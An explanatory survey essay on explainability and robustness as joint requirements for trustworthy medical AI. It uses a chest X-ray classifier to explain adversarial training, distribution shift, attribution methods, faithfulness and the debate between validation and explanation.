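# Explainability and Robustness as Joint Requirements for Trustworthy AI

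## What do explainability and robustness mean?

People want AI systems to be explainable and robust in high-stakes settings, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or rights. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output. Robustness is the degree to which a system's outputs stay correct when its inputs change because of noise, deliberate tampering, or a move to a setting where the data look different.

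Neither "explainability" nor "robustness" has a settled technical meaning. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas that researchers use and found that some papers use "robustness" for a property of explanations that others call "stability" or even "fidelity". The example of a chest X-ray classifier helps to keep the meanings apart. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses a typical one, CheXNet, a 121-layer neural network that assigns X-rays to diagnostic categories.

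### The model, its loss and its input gradient

A computer stores an X-ray as a list of brightness values. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. Each image was 225 by 225 pixels, or 50,625 numbers at one value per pixel. Let x be the image and y its correct label. The model f is a long calculation that turns x into a probability for each label, and its parameters θ are the millions of adjustable numbers in that calculation.

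The loss, L(x, y; θ), measures how wrong the model is on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1. Ordinary training adjusts θ until the average loss over the training images is small.

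We can instead hold θ fixed and vary the image. Each pixel then has a derivative, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of all 50,625 rates is the input gradient. Attackers compute it for the loss to learn which pixels to alter, and people who want an explanation compute it for the score of the predicted label to learn which pixels the output depends on. Much of the technical connection between robustness and explainability comes from this shared use of the input gradient.

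### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the theory that most later work builds on. The simplest attack they discuss, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

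x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y; θ))

A radiologist may not notice the changes, but together they can have a large effect. If each pixel's step raises the loss by only 0.0001 and the effects simply add, 50,625 steps raise it by about 5. That is enough to lower the model's probability for the correct diagnosis from near 100 percent to below 1 percent. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it moves more than ε from the original.

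Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its output correct under the worst small change an attacker may make. Adversarial training aims at it directly, by solving a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the image, and ‖δ‖ is its size under some norm, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change of size at most ε that increases the loss most. E is the average of this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates θ on the altered versions.

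With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 89 percent accuracy against their strongest attacks on handwritten digits and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. According to the formula, if the loss is small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack works. But PGD only searches for the worst δ, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss isolated points with higher loss. Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a proof covering every input within a given range. The formula also doesn't cover changes larger than ε or of another kind. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reviews evaluations in which chest X-ray classifiers remain vulnerable, in some cases even after adversarial training.

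### Noise and distribution shift

Most of what goes wrong with an X-ray has no attacker behind it. A sensor adds grain. A hospital buys a new scanner, or the classifier moves to a clinic with older patients. Changes like the last two are distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and distributional robustness is the ability to keep performance up in spite of it. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of 380 papers, point out that the literature uses overlapping names here, and strictly speaking noise shifts the distribution too. The tests differ enough to justify three rows:

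| Kind of robustness | What changes in the X-ray example | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | An attacker picks the most harmful δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | The worst loss over all allowed δ |
| To ordinary noise | The sensor adds a random δ | The average loss over random δ |
| Distributional | Images and labels come from a new hospital, scanner or patient group | The average loss over the new distribution |

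Success in one row does not guarantee success in the next, partly because of the arithmetic above. An attacker chooses all 50,625 pixel steps so that each one raises the loss. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel. Their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is about 225 times smaller, roughly 0.02 instead of 5. A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still be fooled by an attack too faint to see.

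Adversarial training fails to cover distribution shift for a different reason. A change in contrast can alter thousands of pixels by far more than ε. A shift can also break the relation between image and diagnosis. Suppose one hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of the film. The mark is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A change of size ε cannot erase the mark, so training against such changes does little to stop the network from relying on it.

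Experiments support this, though the evidence has some weaknesses. When Martínez-Martínez and colleagues raised the contrast of their test X-rays, adversarially trained networks remained sensitive to the change. Networks trained on high-contrast images handled it best but were weaker under attack. The team's combined method did well on both tests, though it scored 3 to 5 percentage points below plain adversarial training under the stronger attacks. However, the combined method had also been trained on high-contrast images, and the shift was simulated, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform at a hospital its developers hadn't planned for.

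Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four image encoders (networks that turn a chest X-ray into a summary for a small classifier) against attacks, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. They scored each by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every sick patient is ranked above every healthy one. CheXWorld started at 0.58 and lost at most 0.01 under noise and both attacks, but fell to 0.47 when the contrast rose. I-JEPA, trained on everyday photographs, had the opposite weakness. It dropped from 0.65 to 0.53 under one attack and to 0.54 under noise, but lost only 0.03 when the contrast rose. All four encoders started from poor scores and the test set had 1,000 images, so the opposite patterns in these two models deserve more weight than any single score. The attackers could also only query the model, without access to its gradients, so CheXWorld's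 small losses under attack are weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

Different distribution shifts also affect models differently. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), a change of scanner altered the performance of chest X-ray classifiers more than a change in the patients' recorded sex, whose effects were more variable and harder to predict. Few developers used to test for such shifts. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a 2019 count of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI, of which fewer than 6 percent included a test on outside data.

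### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One of the two ways to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow directly. A rule such as "if the heart is wider than half the chest, flag an enlarged heart" is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does. Models that work from raw pixels can rarely use rules this short. A compromise is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts findings a doctor would recognise and then computes the diagnosis from those findings alone.

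The other approach leaves the complex network unchanged and applies a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. Four types of explanation are most common. The first three are attributions, which score each input feature for its part in the output.

- A **saliency map** takes the input gradient of the predicted label's score and draws its size at each pixel as a heat map over the X-ray.
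- **LIME** hides random patches of the image many times over, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
- **SHAP** gives each feature its Shapley value, an idea from game theory: the change in output when that feature joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could join.
- A **counterfactual explanation** comes from a search for a small change to the input that would change the output, such as "without the pale patch in the lower left lung, the classifier would have answered normal".

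LIME balances accuracy against brevity by minimising the mismatch between the linear model and the network near the image, plus a penalty for each extra feature in the explanation.

For example, SHAP can treat the two lungs as two features. The classifier's pneumonia score might be 0.9 with both lungs visible, 0.5 with only the left, 0.3 with only the right and 0.1 with neither. The left lung raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The right lung raises the score by 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, which is exactly the difference between the scores for the full image and the blank one. This property is called completeness. Two features have only four combinations, but 50,625 pixels have far too many to try, so in practice the methods sample combinations or group pixels into patches.

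Searching for a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that flips the model's output, is almost the same as an attacker's search for an adversarial example. The difference is that a useful counterfactual must be a change people can recognise and make sense of. In lending, it should ideally also give the applicant recourse, a change they can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

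### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the case of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence; if the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the wrong grounds. (American lenders, who must by law state their reasons for refusing a loan, face the same problem.) A widely used measure comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

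infidelity = E over I of [ ( I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a substantial change to the image, such as blanking out a region. The formula compares the drop in output that the scores predict with the actual drop. In the two-lung case, blanking the left lung lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6, but SHAP's value predicts a drop of 0.5. No pair of scores could match every such drop, because an attribution gives each lung its own score even though the lungs affect the output jointly.

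The choice of I determines which explanation is best. Yeh and colleagues proved that the plain gradient is the best possible explanation when the changes are vanishingly small and affect one pixel at a time, while Shapley values are best for a particular mix of random subsets. Both are faithful, but to different aspects of the model. Shanklin and colleagues compare infidelity with two other accepted measures. One keeps only the highlighted part of the input and checks whether the score stays high, and the other deletes the highlighted part and checks whether the score drops sharply. Any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, so calling an explanation "faithful" means little without naming the measure. For example, when pneumonia is plain in both lungs, a map of the left lung alone can pass the keeping test and fail the deleting test.

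Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues measure its opposite with max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the explanation of x and the explanation of any image within a radius r of x. Max-sensitivity has the same form as the inner part of the min-max problem, with the change in the explanation in place of the loss.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. It also differs from causability, Holzinger's term for the extent to which an explanation gives a person a measured level of causal understanding. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, review tests in which researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers. Several methods that produce cleaner-looking heat maps than the plain gradient still produced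 much the same maps. In a heat map for a chest X-ray, a crisp outline of the ribs and lungs may therefore come more from the edges in the image than from anything the network computes.

An explanation can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a vendor's software displays the same heat map, highlighting both lungs, for every patient. Its max-sensitivity is zero, so it is perfectly stable, and many doctors would find it plausible. But it is worthless, because it would look the same even if the classifier were relying on the mark in the corner of the film. Yeh and colleagues call this the "vacuous constant explanation", and it is why stability alone cannot be the goal.

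In the opposite case, the classifier is fragile. An attacker makes an invisible change to the X-ray, and the pneumonia score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while the score for a blank image stays at 0.1. By completeness, the SHAP values must add up to 0.8 before the attack and 0.1 after it. A faithful explanation of an unstable model must therefore be unstable too, because an explanation that stayed the same would be false for at least one of the two images.

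Making an explanation more stable does not always make it less faithful. Raw gradients are often noisier than the model's output, and Yeh and colleagues showed that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby images can improve both properties. Subhash and colleagues cite other experiments in which heavier averaging made explanations much less faithful. How much averaging is safe seems to depend on the model and the method.

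### Three questions that people run together

Robustness concerns only the model's outputs, not its explanations. A tester alters the X-ray with an adversarial attack or noise, or uses X-rays from a different hospital, and checks whether the diagnosis is still right.

To test whether an explanation is robust, the tester changes the input in ways that do not affect the diagnosis and checks whether the heat map moves. A robust model can still have explanations that are not robust. Suppose a classifier's score is the higher of two numbers, one for each lung. If the left lung is at 0.51 and the right at 0.50, the gradient lies entirely on the left lung, so the heat map highlights only that lung. A tiny change to the input can swap the two numbers. The score is still 0.51, but the heat map moves entirely to the right lung, even though it is faithful to the model both times.

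*Does the explanation show whether the model is robust?* The answer depends on the kind of robustness. A faithful heat map that highlights the corner mark is a good warning that the model may fail at another hospital. The same map may be no help in judging whether the model can withstand attacks. How much a small attack can change the loss depends on the overall size of the gradient, and software commonly discards that information by rescaling the map to fill the colour range before displaying it. Two networks can therefore produce identical maps even if one is a hundred times as sensitive to tampering as the other.

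## Why ask for both at once?

A hospital's X-ray classifier could pass every robustness test without giving reasons for its outputs, or it could explain every output and still fail when the scanner changes. Each property takes money and effort to achieve, so anyone who requires both should justify it. Andreas Holzinger, an Austrian computer scientist who works on medical AI, makes a short case for both in *The Next Frontier* (2021). He argues that the best-performing models are fragile and opaque, and that experts who can see a model's reasons can help make it more robust.

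He made the same case that year in an invited talk at XAI4Debugging, a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The programme lists the talk for 14 December 2021, and the abstract that NeurIPS published as *Explainability and robustness* follows the paper's abstract almost sentence for sentence.

### Holzinger's argument

The argument starts from Holzinger's claim that real data are rarely independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Much of machine learning assumes that they are, which means that all examples come from one unchanging source and that none affects another. Hospital data break both parts of the assumption, because one patient may contribute several X-rays and next year's patients will differ from this year's. Holzinger offers no measurements for his claim, but hardly anyone in the field would dispute it. He adds that cleaning the data is an unreliable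 cure, because careless cleaning can lower their quality.

Holzinger next argues that image classifiers are fragile. He cites work showing that blur, noise and changes of contrast can make them much less accurate, as well as the 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. He illustrates the problem with a picture of a skin lesion whose classification flips between benign and malignant after a tiny change. This is the best-supported step, although all the experiments are other people's. But Holzinger doesn't clearly separate adversarial changes from random noise. He describes adversarial changes as "salt-and-pepper noise", which means random black and white specks, and then gives the formula for the fast gradient sign method, whose changes are not random.

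The most successful models are also opaque. They have so many dimensions and non-linear steps that experts struggle to interpret them or derive causal relationships from them. Opacity and poor robustness therefore occur in the same models, but that alone isn't a reason to treat them together, because the two faults could be unrelated.

Causality links explainability and robustness. Holzinger draws on the principle of prediction invariance from Prosperi and colleagues (2020), which holds that the true causal model is among those whose accuracy stays the same across settings. Suppose five hospitals test several pneumonia classifiers. A classifier that responds to the changes pneumonia produces in the lungs should be about equally accurate at all five, but one that responds to the mark that one hospital's portable machine prints on the film will lose accuracy at the other four. A search for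 causal models is therefore also a search for robust ones, and doctors are more likely to recognise the reasons for their predictions. But a model with stable accuracy isn't necessarily causal. If all five hospitals use the same portable machine, a classifier that relies on its mark can be equally accurate at all of them.

Someone still has to tell which features are causal. Holzinger thinks the most important contribution of explanations is to clarify what is cause and what is effect, so that artefacts do not end up in the model, but he cites no study in which experts managed this. A heat map can show that the output depends on the mark, but the radiologist has to know that the mark has nothing to do with pneumonia. At the same NeurIPS workshop, Julius Adebayo gave an invited talk on how difficult it is even to detect reliance on spurious signals with post-hoc explanations.

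In the last step the expert works on the model itself. Part of the job is to say what the model should be robust to. The min-max formula of adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes, and Holzinger points out that the right set depends on the domain. A radiologist knows, for example, that a slightly darker exposure leaves the diagnosis alone and that a new shadow may not. Holzinger also sketches a procedure for revising a model that works on patient records:

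1. An algorithm takes one patient's record and swaps in values from similar patients with a different outcome until the model's output changes. The values come from real patients, so the altered record should stay realistic.
2. The algorithm stores the swaps as a path and repeats the process, which yields a graph of what-if changes.
3. An expert studies the graph alongside a single decision tree that summarises the model, and changes the graph where it conflicts with medical knowledge.
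4. The effects of these edits on the tree suggest rules for revising the model's input, for instance by deleting a link between two kinds of data.

Holzinger reports no test of whether revising a model in this way makes it more robust. His evidence is psychological research on how children and adults infer causes from a few observations, and he calls humans a "robust proxy" in decision making. But Elsayed and colleagues (2018), whom he also cites, built adversarial examples that fool people as well as computers, at least when people see them only briefly. Holzinger also says that an expert can help "sometimes, of course not always".

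Petkovic (2022), in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, describes a more practical way to use explanations to improve robustness. Developers rank the features by importance, keep the top few and retrain. In his group's biomedical work on tabular data, the top 2 to 4 percent of features gave almost the same accuracy as the full set. Petkovic expects a smaller model to yield more dependable accuracy estimates because there are more patients for each feature. His figures show that pruning barely reduces accuracy on the original kind of data, but they don't show that it improves accuracy at a new hospital.

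### Causability

An expert can repair a model only if she understands the explanation. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) coined the word "causability", on the pattern of "usability", for how well an explanation produces that understanding. They define an explanation as having high causability if it brings an expert to a required level of causal understanding in a particular setting effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction. They consider causability a property of a person. Explainability, in their usage, is a technical property of a system, where a method marks the parts of the input or the model that contributed to an output.

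A heat map that highlights the lower left lung provides explainability. To measure its causability, we would have to test whether the radiologist who reads it can say why that area mattered and whether the model's answer would change without it. Two radiologists may draw different conclusions from the same map, and a student may draw none. Holzinger later helped to develop a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, to measure causability.

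Holzinger and colleagues focus on the explanations physicians give one another in medical reports, which usually appeal to causes. Most networks learn correlations, so Holzinger and colleagues argue that the causability of a machine's explanation can be measured only if the model is causal or someone maps its features to the expert's causal concepts. Most machine-learning methods do not supply a causal model, so the main task is to define that mapping. In 2021 Holzinger proposed interfaces that would let doctors ask the system what-if questions.

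The definition of causability omits faithfulness. A vendor could show the radiologist a clear explanation of how pneumonia clouds the lung, and she might follow every causal step even though the classifier was responding to the mark in the corner. Whether this counts as high causability depends on whether she is supposed to understand the disease or the model. Causability can supplement a test of faithfulness but not replace it.

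### The case for validation alone

Some ethicists and medical researchers would require robustness but drop the demand for explanations, or at least give it lower priority. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine is already full of opaque decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. London holds that when knowledge of causes is patchy, being able to produce and verify good results can matter more than being able to explain them.

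In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if she has good evidence that the algorithm is usually right. That evidence can come from validation tests, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement, none of which requires looking inside the model. But Durán and Jongsma limit the claim to belief. A doctor who is justified in believing that a tumour is malignant may still need further reasons to operate, since that decision also depends on what the patient wants. Commentators questioned this limit, and *Response to our reviewers* lists among their common worries that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

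Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also argue that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation on many different populations instead. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), replying to such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the critics' argument that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them and so fall back on intuition. A doctor who sees a heat map over a kidney will assume that the network recognised a kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same place. Babic and colleagues (2021) call the result "ersatz understanding", as HealthExec reported in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

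*Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) reports that slight noise or movement of an electrode can shift the heat map explaining a model's prediction from a heart trace, even when the prediction stays the same. It adds that an appealing picture can lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds few prospective studies of whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors. This shortage most weakens the case made by advocates of explanation, because they are asking hospitals to add something.

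### What validation can miss

The dispute is largely about whether tests can cover the conditions in which people will use a model. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a real case like the mark in the corner. A pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from several hospitals had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room device, and patients X-rayed with that device had pneumonia more often. This shortcut would have improved the classifier's score on further images from the same hospitals, so testers would have needed images from elsewhere to find the fault. A faithful explanation could reveal it before the model goes to another hospital, and would also show the developers what to fix.

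Boge and Mosig's history of scurvy answers the aspirin example well. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed by trial that lemons cured the disease, but the remedy kept failing in practice, and doctors disputed it for more than a century. Boiling the juice or letting it touch copper made it useless, and limes worked less well than lemons. Nobody knew why until the discovery of vitamin C. Lind's trial had shown that lemons worked under its own conditions, and the explanation allowed people to work out which changes in those conditions mattered. This is the strongest reason for wanting explanations and robustness together. However, it supports explanations that scientists can test by experiment, and a heat map explains far less than the discovery of vitamin C did. Boge and Mosig also mention lithium, which doctors use for bipolar disorder because trials support it, although its mechanism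 remains uncertain.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false one. Developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial, and still run the trial. In response to the comparison with drugs, they point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because complex tools have failure modes that somebody must control. They also defend explanations for individual patients where the input features have a clear meaning. A doctor can judge whether it is sensible for a risk score to rest on body mass index and blood glucose, but it is much harder to judge a patch of pixels. They concede, though, that an explanation can be read causally only if the model is causal, which weakens Holzinger's hope that explanations will clarify cause and effect. They have also softened their main claim. The preprint, *Why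 we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", and the published version calls it "a useful tool".

A system's validated accuracy may also fail to benefit patients. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. It was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. They seem to have ignored many of the alerts. Possible causes include the lack of explanations, poor training and the number of false alarms, but Hildt notes that no study has investigated the reasons.

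The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Ghassemi wants explanations to be used for auditing and monitoring systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks. Explanations used this way are better at revealing possible problems than at ruling them out. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* (2026) points out that a heat map that repeatedly highlights the borders of the image gives developers cause for concern, while one that highlights the tumour gives them only a hypothesis to check. The same review accepts that a model can be clinically useful without a full explanation if its calibration, safety and performance on outside data are adequate.

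Whether the doctor should see an explanation for each patient is still disputed. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote offers a sensible way to decide, which is to treat opacity as a problem to the extent that it keeps people from ensuring that a model generalises or from combining its output well with a clinician's judgement. On that view, a hospital might need explanations for one tool and not for another. Hildt reaches a similar conclusion from her cases, and says the general debate persists partly because data are lacking.

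### Interpretable models instead of explained ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes applications should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, it would amount to the same model and we could discard the black box. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor cannot know whether it is wrong for the patient she is treating.

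Rudin argues that simple models, usually criticised as less accurate, often lose no accuracy when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. One of her examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Cinà and colleagues also cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score.

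Interpretable models also provide better evidence for Holzinger's claim about artefacts than anything in his 2021 paper. Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose work Holzinger and colleagues discussed in 2019, built a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia that shows the effect of each feature as a separate, readable curve. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Doctors could see the mistake and remove it, and the method was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

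An interpretable model can still be fragile. The rule "If the film has a mark in the corner, report pneumonia" is clear, but its clarity helps only if someone reads it and recognizes that it is wrong. Rudin's proposal therefore makes faults easier to find but does not reduce the need for testing.

Rudin's proposal is hardest to apply to images. Petkovic thinks abandoning black boxes altogether is impractical because it would exclude so many well-developed methods. Cinà and colleagues would use a simple model whenever possible and otherwise weigh any loss of accuracy case by case. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, disputes Rudin's premise that an approximate explanation is not good enough. An approximation can still improve a doctor's working knowledge of the system, raise the combined accuracy of doctor and machine, and help the doctor justify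 a decision. This reply does not answer Rudin's point about the one patient in ten, because a method can help on average and still mislead in a particular case.

### From explanation to control

By 2024 Holzinger had put his name to a proposal that does without explainability as a requirement. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger argue that official definitions of trustworthy AI ask for too much. For many large and complex systems, they say, meeting these definitions is difficult or impossible. People cannot usually explain their own decisions either, a point that Holzinger and colleagues had already made in 2019. With human decision-makers we mostly check whether the results are acceptable and step in when they aren't. Kieseberg and colleagues want to treat machines the same way, under the name "Controllable AI", which has two requirements:

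1. Controls must detect when a system strays too far from its target or typical behaviour.
2. People must have a way to recalibrate the system or shut it down when that happens.

They compare this with digestion, which most people do not understand, but they notice quickly when it goes wrong. They suggest techniques such as checking the training data for bias and poisoning, setting fixed rules that block harmful decisions, building a deliberate back door through which operators can take over, and keeping a simpler non-AI process to fall back on. Designers should assume from the start that the system will fail.

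In 2021, Holzinger hoped that explainability and robustness would keep humans in control. The newer proposal keeps that goal but builds in human control directly, without first requiring the model to be explainable or reliable. Explainability still has a role, because one suggested check compares the system's output with that of a far simpler, explainable model. For an X-ray classifier, the simpler model could be a rule that measures the heart's width and raises an alarm when the classifier labels a clearly enlarged heart as normal.

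Kieseberg and colleagues describe no experiment, and their proposal looks stronger against some failures than others. If a new scanner suddenly doubles the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, a monitor can detect the change. But if an attacker changes one patient's result from pneumonia to normal, the output looks like thousands of correct ones, and only an independent check of that X-ray would reveal the error. A shortcut that works at the current hospital also causes no unusual behaviour until conditions change.

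## Does robust training make a model easier to explain?

There is fair evidence that adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to explain. People can recognise the object more easily in the input gradients of robust networks than in those of ordinary ones, and in some careful tests the clearer gradients were also more faithful. The evidence that training on explanations makes a model robust is weaker.

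### The linear case

The connection is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Write the score as w·x, and let a positive score mean pneumonia. The gradient of this score is w, whatever the image, so w is both the saliency map and the attacker's guide. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, and the changes add up:

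largest possible change = ε · Σ |wᵢ|

Suppose one classifier has 10,000 pixel weights of 0.01, and another has 100 weights of 0.1 and ignores all other pixels. Both sets of weights have a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squares) of 1, so random noise disturbs the two scores equally. But the absolute weights add up to 100 in the first classifier and only 10 in the second, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.01 can move the first score by 1.0 and the second by 0.1. The sparser model is therefore more robust to this attack, and it is also easier to read because a radiologist has 100 pixels to check instead of 10,000.

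This advantage depends on the kind of limit placed on the attacker. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image instead of to each pixel, the attacker can shift a classifier's score by at most ε times the length of w, which is the same for both classifiers.

Adversarial training pushes a linear model towards the sparse solution. The label y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 for normal. The worst attack reduces the margin by which the model is right from y(w·x) to y(w·x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|. Because the attack takes ε off the margin for each unit of weight, training gives a pixel weight only if that pixel predicts the label well enough to make up for the loss.

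Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed an artificial classification problem. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95 percent of the time. Many weak features each lean towards the correct label by a tiny amount η, with noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, for example, each one alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average is right more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses each lean, and the accuracy of the average falls below 1 percent. The same shift can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95 percent. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy on this problem gets at most 19 percent under attack, however much training data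 there is.

They also proved that adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely only on the strong feature. The resulting model is as easy to interpret as a model can be, but about four percentage points less accurate. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, the ordinary one used even pixels weakly related to the label, and the robust one did not.

However, a model that relies on one strong feature isn't always a good one. Suppose the strong feature is the portable machine's mark in the corner of the X-ray. An attacker limited to a small ε can't erase the mark but can overwrite the faint signs of pneumonia in the lungs, so adversarial training would shift weight from those signs to the mark.

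### Why deep networks may differ

None of this necessarily holds for a deep network. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a deep network's gradient varies from image to image and describes how the score changes only very close to each one. The score can be nearly flat at an image and steep a short distance away. The map would then show little sensitivity, even though an attack within ε would succeed.

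A deep network can also resist an attack without using fewer pixels. For example, it can combine thousands of pixels and pass the total through a unit that ignores small changes. The network could then be robust even though its gradient covers the whole picture, so experiments are needed to find out whether robust networks have readable gradients.

### Gradients that people recognise

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a reduced version of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), both with and without PGD attacks. They then displayed the gradient of the loss for individual images. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like static. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people use to recognise the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping the values for display.

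Robust training also changed the networks' mistakes. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with a far larger ε than in training, up to 50 times larger on the ImageNet photographs. The altered picture looked like a noisy copy of the original when the network was ordinary, but often looked like a member of another class when it was robust. The robust networks' adversarial examples were therefore close to counterfactual explanations, since they showed changes that a person would also accept as reasons for a different label. They are also some evidence that the networks were really robust. Some defences work only by making the gradient useless to attackers, and following such a gradient would not have produced a recognisable animal.

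Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the choice of ε is the cause. People barely notice small pixel changes, and adversarial training forces the network to ignore them too, so people and the network end up depending on more similar features. They called these experiments "only exploratory" and judged the maps by eye.

### Measuring the effect

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the judgement by eye with a number. They define the alignment between an image x and its saliency map g as

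α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

Alignment is high when the map is bright where the image has large values. In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the alignment α(x) equals the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest point where the answer changes. Etmann and colleagues define robustness at x as this distance. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 3 and 4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to the image, the alignment is 5 and an attacker must move the image by 5 to change the answer. With weights of 1 and 0, the alignment and the distance are both 3. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, both are 0 because the image lies on the decision boundary.

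Most image networks consist of pieces that are linear up to a constant. Etmann and colleagues showed that each score in such a network equals x · g plus a remainder from the constants inside it. If g is now the gradient of the gap between the two highest scores, it follows that

estimated distance to the boundary ≤ alignment + |remainder| / ‖g‖

When the remainder is small, a network can be robust at an image only if its gradient lines up with that image. The inequality puts almost no constraint on the relationship between robustness and alignment if the remainder is large.

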